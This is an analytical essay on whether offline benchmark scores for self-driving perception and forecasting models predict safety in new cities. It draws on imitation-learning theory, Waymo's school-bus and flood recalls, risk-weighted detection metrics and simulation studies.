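Engineers train many driving models to copy what human drivers did in recordings, so the training data covers only situations that those drivers got into. Suppose such a model edges a metre too far into a junction while waiting to turn. The human drivers never waited there, so the model has no example of what to do next and may make a worse mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a stretch of driving, and ε the chance of a mistake at each decision while the car is still in familiar situations. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at the start then costs T bad decisions, a mistake one step later costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad decisions is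 at most

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which is on the order of εT². If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected number would be only εT.

In 30 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, T is 300. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a car that recovers immediately makes 0.03 bad decisions on average, while a car in the worst case makes 4.5, or 150 times as many. An open-loop test cannot distinguish the two cars because it puts the model back on the human's path before every decision and so measures only ε.

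This shows that offline scores can badly understate the absolute danger, but it doesn't yet show that they understate the difference between cities. If ε triples in the new city, both totals triple. Compounding makes the cross-city drop misleading only if recovery also gets harder. The number of bad decisions is roughly εT times the average number of decisions each mistake spoils. The figures below are illustrative.

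| | Chance of a mistake, ε | Decisions spoiled per mistake | Bad decisions in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old city | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.15 |
| New city, same recovery | 3 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.45 |
| New city, slower recovery | 3 in 10,000 | 20 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the offline error triples and the time spent driving badly increases twelvefold. A model that learned to correct itself in Phoenix's wide lanes could plausibly recover more slowly in a new city, where it may have less room and fewer familiar cues.

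The standard remedy for compounding errors is to retrain the model with expert feedback. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) let the model drive, had an expert supply the right action for each situation it reached, and retrained it on those actions. Total error then grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T², provided that the expert could recover quickly from each mistake, which is not possible once the car has pulled out in front of a lorry.

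Robotaxi planners replan continually, and a virtual replica of the new city, of the kind Waymo describes, lets the software make and correct mistakes there before launch. The εT² figure is an upper limit for a model without such feedback. It is a good reason to distrust the offline scores of research models trained only by imitation, but a much weaker reason to expect a commercial fleet to drift off course in its next city.

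### Confidence in unfamiliar places

The later stages of a driving stack often depend on how confident the earlier ones are. The planner may slow the car for a low-confidence detection, and the car may call a remote assistant when its software can't determine whether a light is red. These safeguards work only if confidence falls when accuracy does. Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

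Koopman says machine learning "by nature tends to be over-confident" on edge cases, which he regards as a huge technical challenge for remote assistance. In one of his examples, a system trained on dry and wet roads may classify a damp road as completely dry, and the car will then drive as if it had full grip.

Experiments outside driving support him. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) trained models on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on data that differed more and more from the training set. Calibration generally got worse as the difference grew. The usual simple remedy, adjusting the confidence scores on familiar data, did not keep them accurate on unfamiliar data. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, performed best.

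Overconfidence could make a modest cross-city drop much more dangerous. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors per million encounters in the old city and reports low confidence, which triggers a safeguard, for 90% of them. That leaves 100 errors that trigger no safeguard. In the new city it makes 3,000 errors and reports low confidence for only 70%, leaving 900. Total errors triple, but errors that trigger no safeguard increase ninefold. Extra sensors might not catch these either, since Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks' errors were most alike where the networks were most confident.

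The main reply is that a car can compare its models' outputs rather than rely on each model's own confidence score. If the lidar channel detects an object and the camera channel detects none, the disagreement is a warning even when both are fully confident. This doesn't help when both miss the object, so the danger again depends on how often the two channels fail together. A company could also measure calibration directly while specialists supervise its cars in a new city. Robotaxi companies don't publish these figures, and the size of the effect in a commercial fleet is unknown.

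### Rules and customs that benchmarks leave out

Accurate perception may not be enough if the right response depends on local law or custom. Koopman's examples include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green. Some of his examples involve only familiar objects. A car at a stop sign on a fixed pole should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A detector could find the worker, the pole and the sign, and the car could still go when it should wait.

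School buses are the best-documented case. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and the folding stop sign on its side, called a stop arm, is extended. They must stay stopped while children get on or off.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, an unsupervised Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

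Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features meant to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that it was in the bus's way.

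Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars. Reuters' *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in one of them, the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed the company to ask whether it would. Waymo declined, the district's police chief said. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)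 reports that the district recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

On 12 January 2026, a car with the updated software failed in a different way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The safeguard failed because the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Overconfident software can't have been the problem, since the car stopped and requested help.

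On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which says "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

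The problem clearly did not end when Waymo reported that every car had the remedy. Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't mean the fix made things worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA had up to a year afterwards to find more incidents. The rate could have fallen by half and most incidents would still have come later.

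No published account of the school-bus incidents describes a car hitting anyone. In a separate case, a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into that collision.

In early 2026, Koopman made a rough comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Austin's 200 or so Waymos had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, against something like 1 per 100 for everyone else. That comparison is too harsh on Waymo because robotaxis drive much more than private cars. NHTSA's figures for October 2025, about 2 million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles, come to 1,000 miles per car per week, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for distance shrinks the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. Even that is uncertain, since nobody has published how often either group meets a stopped bus, but it does not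 support the claim that Waymo was doing better.

Waymo's broader defence was that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is true, the cars could still be unusually dangerous around school buses. Koopman thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent driver in every situation, so a good average would not excuse a known weakness. One of his readers replied that a fleet that is worse in a few rare situations might be worth having if it prevents many more deaths and injuries overall.

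### New city or old weakness?

The known incidents come from Austin and Atlanta, which were among Waymo's newer cities. Education Week (2026) reported that the Los Angeles school district, where Waymo had operated for longer, had no documented violations. Waymo worked with Austin's schools to record buses' lights in various patterns and conditions, so its engineers may have suspected that something about the local buses was unfamiliar.

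However, differences in how the incidents were detected could produce the same pattern. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car. A city with neither cameras nor attentive bystanders would have no documented violations, even if violations occurred.

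Waymo's own explanation also suggests that the city wasn't the cause. Waymo blames a software release that went to its whole fleet, and the recall covered every car that had it. By this account, the cars had handled school buses properly until the update made them worse everywhere. Waymo presumably adopted the new prediction method because it was better on average, in which case the better average masked a rare failure.

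The August release may not be the full explanation. Koopman points out that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly slow down at all, which doesn't fit a fault that makes a waiting car start moving again. The remote assistant's wrong answer in January was also unrelated to the release.

Most likely, the fleet's shared software handled school buses badly, and Austin was where people could notice it. That would be only mildly reassuring for the next city. Koopman argues that if the fault was old, Waymo had failed to notice or correct it for a long time, and if it was new, millions of earlier miles had not predicted how the current software would behave.

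In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked whether Waymo's approach to school buses varied by location and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters for each city and release would show whether a problem was local or general.

A cross-city accuracy score would almost certainly not have revealed the fault. In the first incident Waymo traced to it, the car slowed to 5 mph for the bus, so it had evidently detected the bus. The nuScenes detection score depends on whether a bus is found, but not on whether its stop arm is out.

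A planning score could even have rewarded the violation. The PDM score has no term for school-bus law, so a car that drives smoothly past the bus without coming close to anyone can score 100. If the benchmark's estimate of safe progress also ignores the stop arm, a car that waits gets no credit for progress and scores 100 × (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 58. A human who obeyed the law would get the same score, and because NAVSIM removes scenes in which the human's path scored badly, the test might never include the scene.

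### Floods, roadworks and emergency scenes

Waymo had a different problem in San Antonio, another of its newer cities. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road there and the water swept it into Salado Creek, according to *Doctors for AVs*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA explained in its recall notice that, on faster roads, the software could let a car slow down and then continue into standing water.

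The weakness extended beyond the area that flooded, since the recall covered the whole active fleet. Detection benchmarks such as nuScenes score objects like cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, but not water on the road. A test with data from a flood-prone city could have exposed the problem only if someone had labeled the water and checked what the car did.

Roadworks are a less clear-cut case. In June 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and, in NHTSA's words, "continue driving at speed". The nuScenes classes include traffic cones and barriers, so a large drop in accuracy on those two classes between cities might have hinted at the problem. But a car can detect every cone and still not recognize that together they close the road.

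The best reply to all of these examples is that a company can restrict its whole fleet within days of finding a fault, whereas a human driver who learns to avoid flooded roads doesn't teach other drivers to do the same. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after the flooding problem, and it suspended freeway rides after the construction-zone problem. But someone has to discover the fault first, and in San Antonio that happened when a car ended up in a creek. Waymo was also willing to restrict freeway driving but not to avoid schools at pick-up time, so the safeguard depends on the company's judgement as well as its engineering.

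Driverless cars have caused problems at emergency scenes in several cities. On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that the agency had documented a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, as The Next Web reported in *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. He wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KPRC AM 950's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). A detector can correctly identify a fire engine while the car blocks its way. Someone might die because of the delay, and neither the detector's accuracy score nor the fleet's crash rate would reflect it.

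Koopman warns that a power cut could leave many robotaxis needing help at once from the same remote assistants, who would not have time to help them all. Offline tests can't reveal this common-cause failure across a fleet because they score one car at a time.

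## The case that these benchmarks measure the wrong thing

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second with ten objects around it. One is a pedestrian standing in its lane 12 metres ahead, and another is a car parked at the roadside 60 metres ahead. The other eight pose no threat. Detector A misses only the parked car, and detector B misses only the pedestrian. Both have a recall of 90%, although A's mistake makes no difference yet and B's could kill someone.

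On the third view, a cross-city drop has the same defect. If a detector loses ten points of recall in a new city, the extra misses could all be harmless, like the parked car, or all lethal, like the pedestrian, so we can infer little about the danger from the drop in either direction. If the error rate C in the formula R = k × C combines harmless and lethal errors, then k depends on the mix, which can change from city to city. The nuScenes benchmark ignores objects more than 50 metres away, so it would not count this parked car, but it treats all misses within that range alike.

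Researchers who hold this view want to weight each error by its effect on driving. They disagree about how to choose the weights.

### Comparing two plans

To test whether a detection error matters, researchers can run a planner on the true objects and again on the detected ones, and see whether the plan changes. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) does this with a neural network trained on 1.2 million driven paths from the nuScenes dataset. The network takes in a map and the last two seconds of object positions. It estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre-wide square of the ground around it, at quarter-second steps over about the next four seconds.

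The two runs produce two sets of probabilities, p from the true objects and q from the detected ones. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

PKL = Σ p(x, t) × ln[p(x, t) / q(x, t)]

summed over every square x and time step t. It is zero if the detections are perfect, and it grows as the two plans diverge.

To score the two detectors, suppose the plan is a single choice between braking and carrying on. The planner gives braking a probability of 90% when the pedestrian is on its list and 10% when the pedestrian is missing. Detector B then scores 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If removing the distant parked car leaves the probabilities unchanged, detector A scores 0.

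Philion and colleagues tested PKL against human opinion. They chose pairs of faulty detections that PKL ranked differently from the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and heading. They asked online workers which fault was more dangerous. The workers' answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, though some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

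However, the amount an error changes the plan doesn't always reflect how dangerous the error is. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a nonexistent traffic cone, which may send the car on a long but safe detour. If the car instead detects a real cone in slightly the wrong place, it may swerve a little and hit the cone. PKL would penalise the first error more.

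Their alternative uses the costs the planner assigns to each possible action. It measures how much an error changes the best action's lead over its rivals, and the score is the largest drop. In one of their illustrations, a collision costs 10 and hard braking costs 5, so braking for the pedestrian is better than carrying on by 5. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner gives carrying on a cost of 0, and braking becomes worse by 5. Braking's lead falls from 5 to −5, so detector B, which makes this error, scores −10. Detector A scores 0 because missing the parked car changes neither cost.

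Li and Yang also found some of the best evidence for the third view. They scored a detector throughout 15 rounds of training. The nuScenes detection score tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor their own score improved much after the seventh round. The later training apparently corrected errors that made little difference to the plan.

Both methods depend on the planner. To show how much, Li and Yang placed an undetected obstacle at various distances in front of a car travelling at 14 metres per second. If the car never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 30 metres to stop. Their score therefore rates failing to detect an obstacle at 30 metres as worse than failing to detect one at 20, because the car would have hit the nearer obstacle even if it had detected it. A car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 20 metres, so for that car, failing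 to detect the nearer obstacle matters a great deal. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner.

The reasoning about unavoidable collisions also leaves out impact speed. If the first car had detected the obstacle at 20 metres, it would still have hit it, but at about 9 metres per second instead of 14, which is a big difference for a pedestrian.

### Ranking objects by collision risk

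A score can avoid depending on a particular planner by using only positions, speeds and the laws of motion. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, sort objects into three ranks and calculate recall separately for each. The ranks depend on what could happen in the time the car needs for an emergency stop:

- An object poses an imminent risk if it and the car would collide while both hold their speed and heading.
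- It poses a potential risk if they could collide when each is free to accelerate, brake or swerve as hard as physically possible.
- Everything else goes into the third rank.

If, as they assume, the car in the example brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared after a computing delay of a tenth of a second, it needs about 1.5 seconds to stop. At a constant speed it would travel 15 metres in that time, so the pedestrian 12 metres ahead is an imminent risk. The parked car is in the third rank because the two cars would still be more than 20 metres apart even if the moving car accelerated as hard as possible and the parked car suddenly drove towards it. Detector A's recall on imminent risks is therefore 100%, and detector B's is 0%.

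Bansal and colleagues applied their ranks to 24 recorded sequences from Waymo's public dataset and found that only 952 of the 27,973 labelled objects, or 3.4%, posed a potential risk. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 objects would include 34 risky ones. If a detector missed 100 more objects in a new city, all of them in the third rank, its overall recall would fall by ten points but its recall on risky objects would not change. If it missed only ten more, all of them risky, its overall recall would fall by one point and its recall on risky objects by 29.

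None of the 27,973 objects posed an imminent risk, as one would expect from competent driving, so the most important of the three scores could not be calculated. The authors conclude that the method needs simulated scenes of dangerous situations. A cross-city comparison would need such scenes for each city, and they would have to reproduce whatever makes that city's road users hard to detect.

Other risk weights are continuous. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1:

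κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

The three parts depend on how far away the object is, how close it will pass if nothing changes, and how soon it will do so. Each part is 1 − (x/Z)², where x is the distance or time and Z is a limit beyond which the part is zero.

This formula does badly on the two detectors. With limits of 20 metres for both distances and 8 seconds for the time, one of the settings the paper reports, the pedestrian directly in the car's path has a κ_r of 1 and therefore a total weight of 1. If the parked car stands 3 metres to the side of the path, its κ_d is 0 because it is far away, but its κ_r is 0.98 and its κ_t is 0.44, so its total weight is 0.99. The total is high whenever any one part is high, and the moving car will pass close to everything parked along the road ahead.

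Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, the weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations. When it could be up to 4 metres away, the rankings differed in 1,425. These counts are weaker support for the third view than they appear, because many of the detectors were already nearly tied. In one example the top two swapped places, but their ordinary scores were 0.722 and 0.717 and their weighted scores were both 0.790 to three decimal places, so the weights did not show that an apparently good detector was dangerous.

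### Adding detection time and severity

Recall also doesn't reflect when the misses happen. At ten frames a second, a detector misses ten frames if it finds a pedestrian one second late or if it loses the pedestrian in ten scattered frames over a minute, but only the late detection is likely to delay braking.

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a score that takes this into account. They first presented the paper at a conference in 2020 and posted it online in December 2025. The score starts from ordinary measures of detection and tracking, then reduces them for late detection and for dangerous misses. Delay is measured from the moment an object comes closer than the safe distance given by Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formulas. A delay of up to 0.1 seconds carries no penalty. Beyond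 that, the time factor falls linearly, reaching zero when the delay equals the time the car needs to brake to a stop. For a car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, detection after 0.9 seconds would roughly halve the score.

For dangerous misses, the method estimates the impact speed and multiplies the score by 0.9 for almost no harm, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for probable death. In one recorded scene, a detector found five of nine objects with no false detections, giving a recall of 56% and a precision of 100%. But it missed a cyclist on a collision course, so its safety score was 0. The researchers had to increase the recorded speeds to create that collision course, for much the same reason that Bansal and colleagues found no imminent risks.

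Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, published a successor in the same month. They dropped detection time because it largely duplicates the question of whether a collision would occur, and they added errors in lane detection. They also replaced the four severity levels with statistical models of real injuries. For a pedestrian, the chance of death or serious injury is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −2.9893 + 0.0013 V² + 0.0286 A

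with V the car's speed, presumably in km/h, and A the pedestrian's age in years.

If detector B's car hits a 40-year-old at 36 km/h, the probability of death or serious injury, P, is 46%. The method treats any value below 50% as no injury, so this collision gets a severity of only 0.37, in the band for bodywork damage at worst. For a 75-year-old, P is 70% and the severity is 0.56. A 50% cut-off makes little sense when nearly half of collisions like the first would kill or seriously injure someone. The formula also needs the pedestrian's age, which someone will usually have to assume.

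Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their score on 159 simulated accidents, using a statistical model of a detector instead of a real one. Ordinary accuracy stayed high, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97. The safety score for objects averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. In one scene, it dropped from 0.74 to 0.04 as an undetected car approached from the left, while F1 never fell below 0.76. This confirms that the score drops in response to the errors it was designed to penalise. The researchers did not test whether a fleet with a lower score would crash more often.

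### From an error table to a probability of failure

These scores are still in arbitrary units. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) instead calculate the probability that the car will break a stated rule. They start from the detector's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each possible reading for each true type of object.

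In their example, a car moves along a row of cells towards a stretch of pavement. If a pedestrian is there, the car must stop exactly one cell before the pavement, and otherwise it must not stop there. For every 15 times a pedestrian is present, the detector reports "pedestrian" 10 times, "object" twice and "empty" 3 times. The controller slows the car down for the first two readings and speeds it up for the third. Combining the error table with these rules gives a Markov chain, which is a list of the states the car can be in and the probability of moving from each to the next. Standard software can then calculate the probability that the car obeys the stopping rule.

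The calculation is simple for a car that starts at 10 cells per step and can change its speed by only 1 per step. It has to slow down nine times in a row, which takes a reading of "pedestrian" or "object" each time, and then read "pedestrian" at the last step in order to stop. The probability is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

A detector that is right two-thirds of the time would stop the car correctly only 9% of the time. The paper prints this figure as 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

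This controller acts on every reading without using previous ones, so one wrong reading can leave the car going too fast to stop. A real driving stack tracks objects over time, so the argument that repeated observations make a car safer can still hold there.

The method could in principle convert a cross-city drop in accuracy into a change in risk. Suppose the same detector recognised pedestrians 99% of the time in the old city and 98% in the new one, and mislabelled the rest as "object" or "empty" equally often. The probability of breaking the rule would rise from about 5% to about 11%. In this case lower accuracy does indicate higher risk, since doubling the error rate roughly doubles the failures.

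But the result is only as good as the error table, and an ordinary table averages over near and far objects, which is the defect raised in the third view. A separate table for each range of distances would be more useful. The method also treats each error as independent of the last, but errors in successive camera frames are far from independent. And the example covers only a stationary pedestrian and classification errors, so we can't yet infer anything about real streets from its probabilities.

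Badithela and colleagues also show that maximising recall does not satisfy every rule, because a detector tuned to miss fewer pedestrians produces more false alarms, which make the car stop more often when nobody is there.

### Do weighted scores predict crashes?

None of these studies compares its score with crashes on real roads. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, proposed a rule that a detected box should cover the whole object as seen from the car and be no farther away than the object. They acknowledged not knowing whether following the rule would make the whole system safer.

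*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that a score based on this rule tracked collision rates in simulation more closely than average precision did. The researchers also retrained SparseDrive to penalise errors on the side of an object nearest the car. Its planned-collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its nuScenes detection score got slightly worse, from 52.4 to 51.5, as one would expect if the usual benchmark rewards the wrong things. However, the improvement, averaged over ten training runs, is fewer than two planned collisions per run on a validation set of 4,819 plans, and planned collisions are a poor guide to real ones.

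The 2026 paper even converts a detection score into crashes per year. It takes an intersection where 5.48 crashes a year would remain after self-driving cars had halved the human rate, and estimates how many more would disappear if roadside sensors raised the cars' risk-weighted detection score by 7.5 points:

crashes prevented = 0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 ≈ 2.8

The 0.8 is an assumed correlation between detection and crashes, and the 5 is a typical spread in detection scores. The 2.34, the square root of 5.48, is how much the yearly crash count would vary by chance. That variation has nothing to do with how well cars detect things, so there is no reason to expect the estimate to be right. By the same formula, the same improvement would prevent every crash at an intersection that had 1.44 a year. The authors say the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

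It is also unclear how often weighting scores for safety changes the conclusion. Gamerdinger and colleagues say that safety scores and ordinary scores agree in most scenarios. Bansal and colleagues found that recall on potential risks rose and fell with ordinary recall, and the three detectors that Li and Yang compared ranked in the same order on the nuScenes detection score, PKL and Li and Yang's own score. On this evidence, detectors that are worse on average are usually also worse at detecting what matters for safety, so a drop in average accuracy gives some information about safety.

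But those comparisons mostly test different detectors in the same places. Moving the same detector to a new city could concentrate errors on one kind of road user in a way that swapping detectors does not. None of these studies reports its score city by city, so we can't tell from them whether the agreement holds between cities. Several use nuScenes, so someone could test this by training a detector on its Boston scenes alone and calculating both the ordinary and the weighted drop in Singapore.

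A planner-based score would need extra care in such a test, because the planner may not have been trained on the new city either. If a planner trained in Boston doesn't react properly to cyclists in Singapore, its plan will be much the same whether or not the detector finds them, so missed cyclists will barely affect the score. A better planner wouldn't help if the object list left out something that mattered, such as a school bus's stop arm.

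## Whether offline accuracy tracks driving quality in simulation

If the usual benchmarks count the wrong errors, a model with a better offline score should drive no better than one with a worse score. Researchers can check this by scoring several models offline, letting each one drive a simulated car in closed loop, and calculating the correlation between the offline and driving scores. A correlation near 1 (or −1, if the offline measure is an error) means that more accurate models reliably drive better, while one near 0 means that the offline score does not predict driving quality.

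In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. They compared each network's steering error with the share of trips it completed in a town absent from its training data. Among the half with the lowest errors, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when the test images included views from cameras turned 30 degrees to either side, which are closer to what a car sees after drifting off course. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded traffic. Wang and colleagues note that the top open-loop entry in that year's nuPlan competition drove poorly when it was in control.

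Many researchers concluded that open-loop scores are nearly worthless. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still calls them "auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality". Newer experiments suggest that how well these scores track driving quality depends heavily on which part of the driving stack is scored and how.

### Detection

Offline scores track driving quality most closely for detection. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. They connected each detector to the same planner, which drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The number of collisions had a correlation of 0.90 with average precision and 0.91 with the nuScenes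 detection score.

These results count against the view that average precision measures the wrong thing. Schreier and colleagues also tested a planner-based measure, the distance between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detected ones, but its correlation with collisions was only 0.77. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation for average precision to 0.96. The critics seem to be right that some objects matter more than others, but a crude weight based on distance worked better than comparing planned paths. A more sophisticated planner-based score, such as Li and Yang's, might have done better, but Schreier and colleagues did not test it.

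The experiment's conditions also made it easier for offline scores to track driving quality. The car had only one sensor, so no other sensor could detect an object it missed, and the simulator supplied the lane positions and traffic-light colours. Detection errors were therefore one of the few things that could go wrong. Training was stopped midway for half of the detectors, which probably widened the range of quality. The offline scores also came from logs of the same drives in which collisions were counted. They therefore covered dangerous situations that a detector's own errors had caused, which a benchmark recorded by a human driver would not have contained.

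### Forecasting

A company that takes a prediction model to a new city cares less about the model's error than about how that error affects its planner's driving. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this effect. They trained six prediction models on four public datasets and tested them on a held-out fifth, nuPlan. They also chose 50 nuPlan scenes in which road users had to react to one another, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, and had two planners drive through them using each model's forecasts.

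The simple planner considers only the most likely path of each road user. The contingency planner prepares for several possible paths and delays its choice until it is clear which one the road user is taking. For comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues also tested both planners with perfect foresight and with forecasts from simple rules of motion. Errors below are average displacement errors in metres for the best of six predicted paths. The driving score runs from 0 to 1.

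| Forecasts from | Error, familiar datasets | Error, nuPlan | Error, 50 hard scenes | Simple planner: score (collisions) | Contingency planner: score (collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 (6) | 0.88 (1) |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.65 (7) | 0.84 (3) |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.69 (5) | 0.84 (2) |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.70 (6) | 0.82 (4) |
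| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 (8) | 0.85 (1) |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.07 | 0.59 (7) | 0.79 (4) |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 0.58 (7) | 0.81 (2) |
| Rules of motion | 2.23 | 1.85 | 1.52 | 0.70 (9) | 0.75 (2) |

The models lost little accuracy when moved to an unfamiliar dataset. Wayformer's error rose by 7 centimetres, and Autobot-Mini's fell. Wayformer's error rose by another 30 centimetres when it moved from ordinary nuPlan scenes to hard ones. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to the difficulty of the scenes, though the planner's own behaviour may have contributed. Averaging the accuracy drop between cities over ordinary traffic could therefore hide most of the loss in the situations where forecasts matter.

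Differences of a few centimetres in forecast error had no visible effect on the driving. With the contingency planner, the scores dropped only when the error in simulation reached about 1.3 metres. The choice of planner mattered much more. The simple planner had six collisions even when given everyone's exact future path, while the contingency planner had two using forecasts based only on rules of motion. This is good evidence that a careful planner compensates for most forecasting errors.

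However, the fifty 15-second scenes total only 12.5 minutes of driving, so the difference between MTR's four collisions and MTR-Mini's one could easily be chance. The simple planner's trouble with Autobot is easier to explain, because Autobot's forecasts jumped from one moment to the next more than any other model's and the planner kept changing its plan in response. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this because they score only one forecast per scene.

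A forecast can also have low average error but come too late. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained driving networks on Waymo's public motion data, then trained a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to read its forecast of where a nearby vehicle would go. Before collisions in simulation, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time, but needs about 13 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

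When Jeon and colleagues altered the internal forecast, the network's plan changed in 113 of 181 cases, often for the better, so the forecasts seem to influence the driving. But they only read the new plans from the network and did not drive them. They also compared the moments before collisions with average driving rather than with near misses, so we can't tell whether a late forecast separates a crash from a near miss.

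Another of their results may be relevant to new cities. When they removed all the other vehicles from a scene, the networks left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier to drive. The networks apparently depended on other traffic. If quieter or busier streets in another city have a similar effect, a forecasting score would not show it, because an empty road has no other road users whose movements can be forecast.

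### Planned paths

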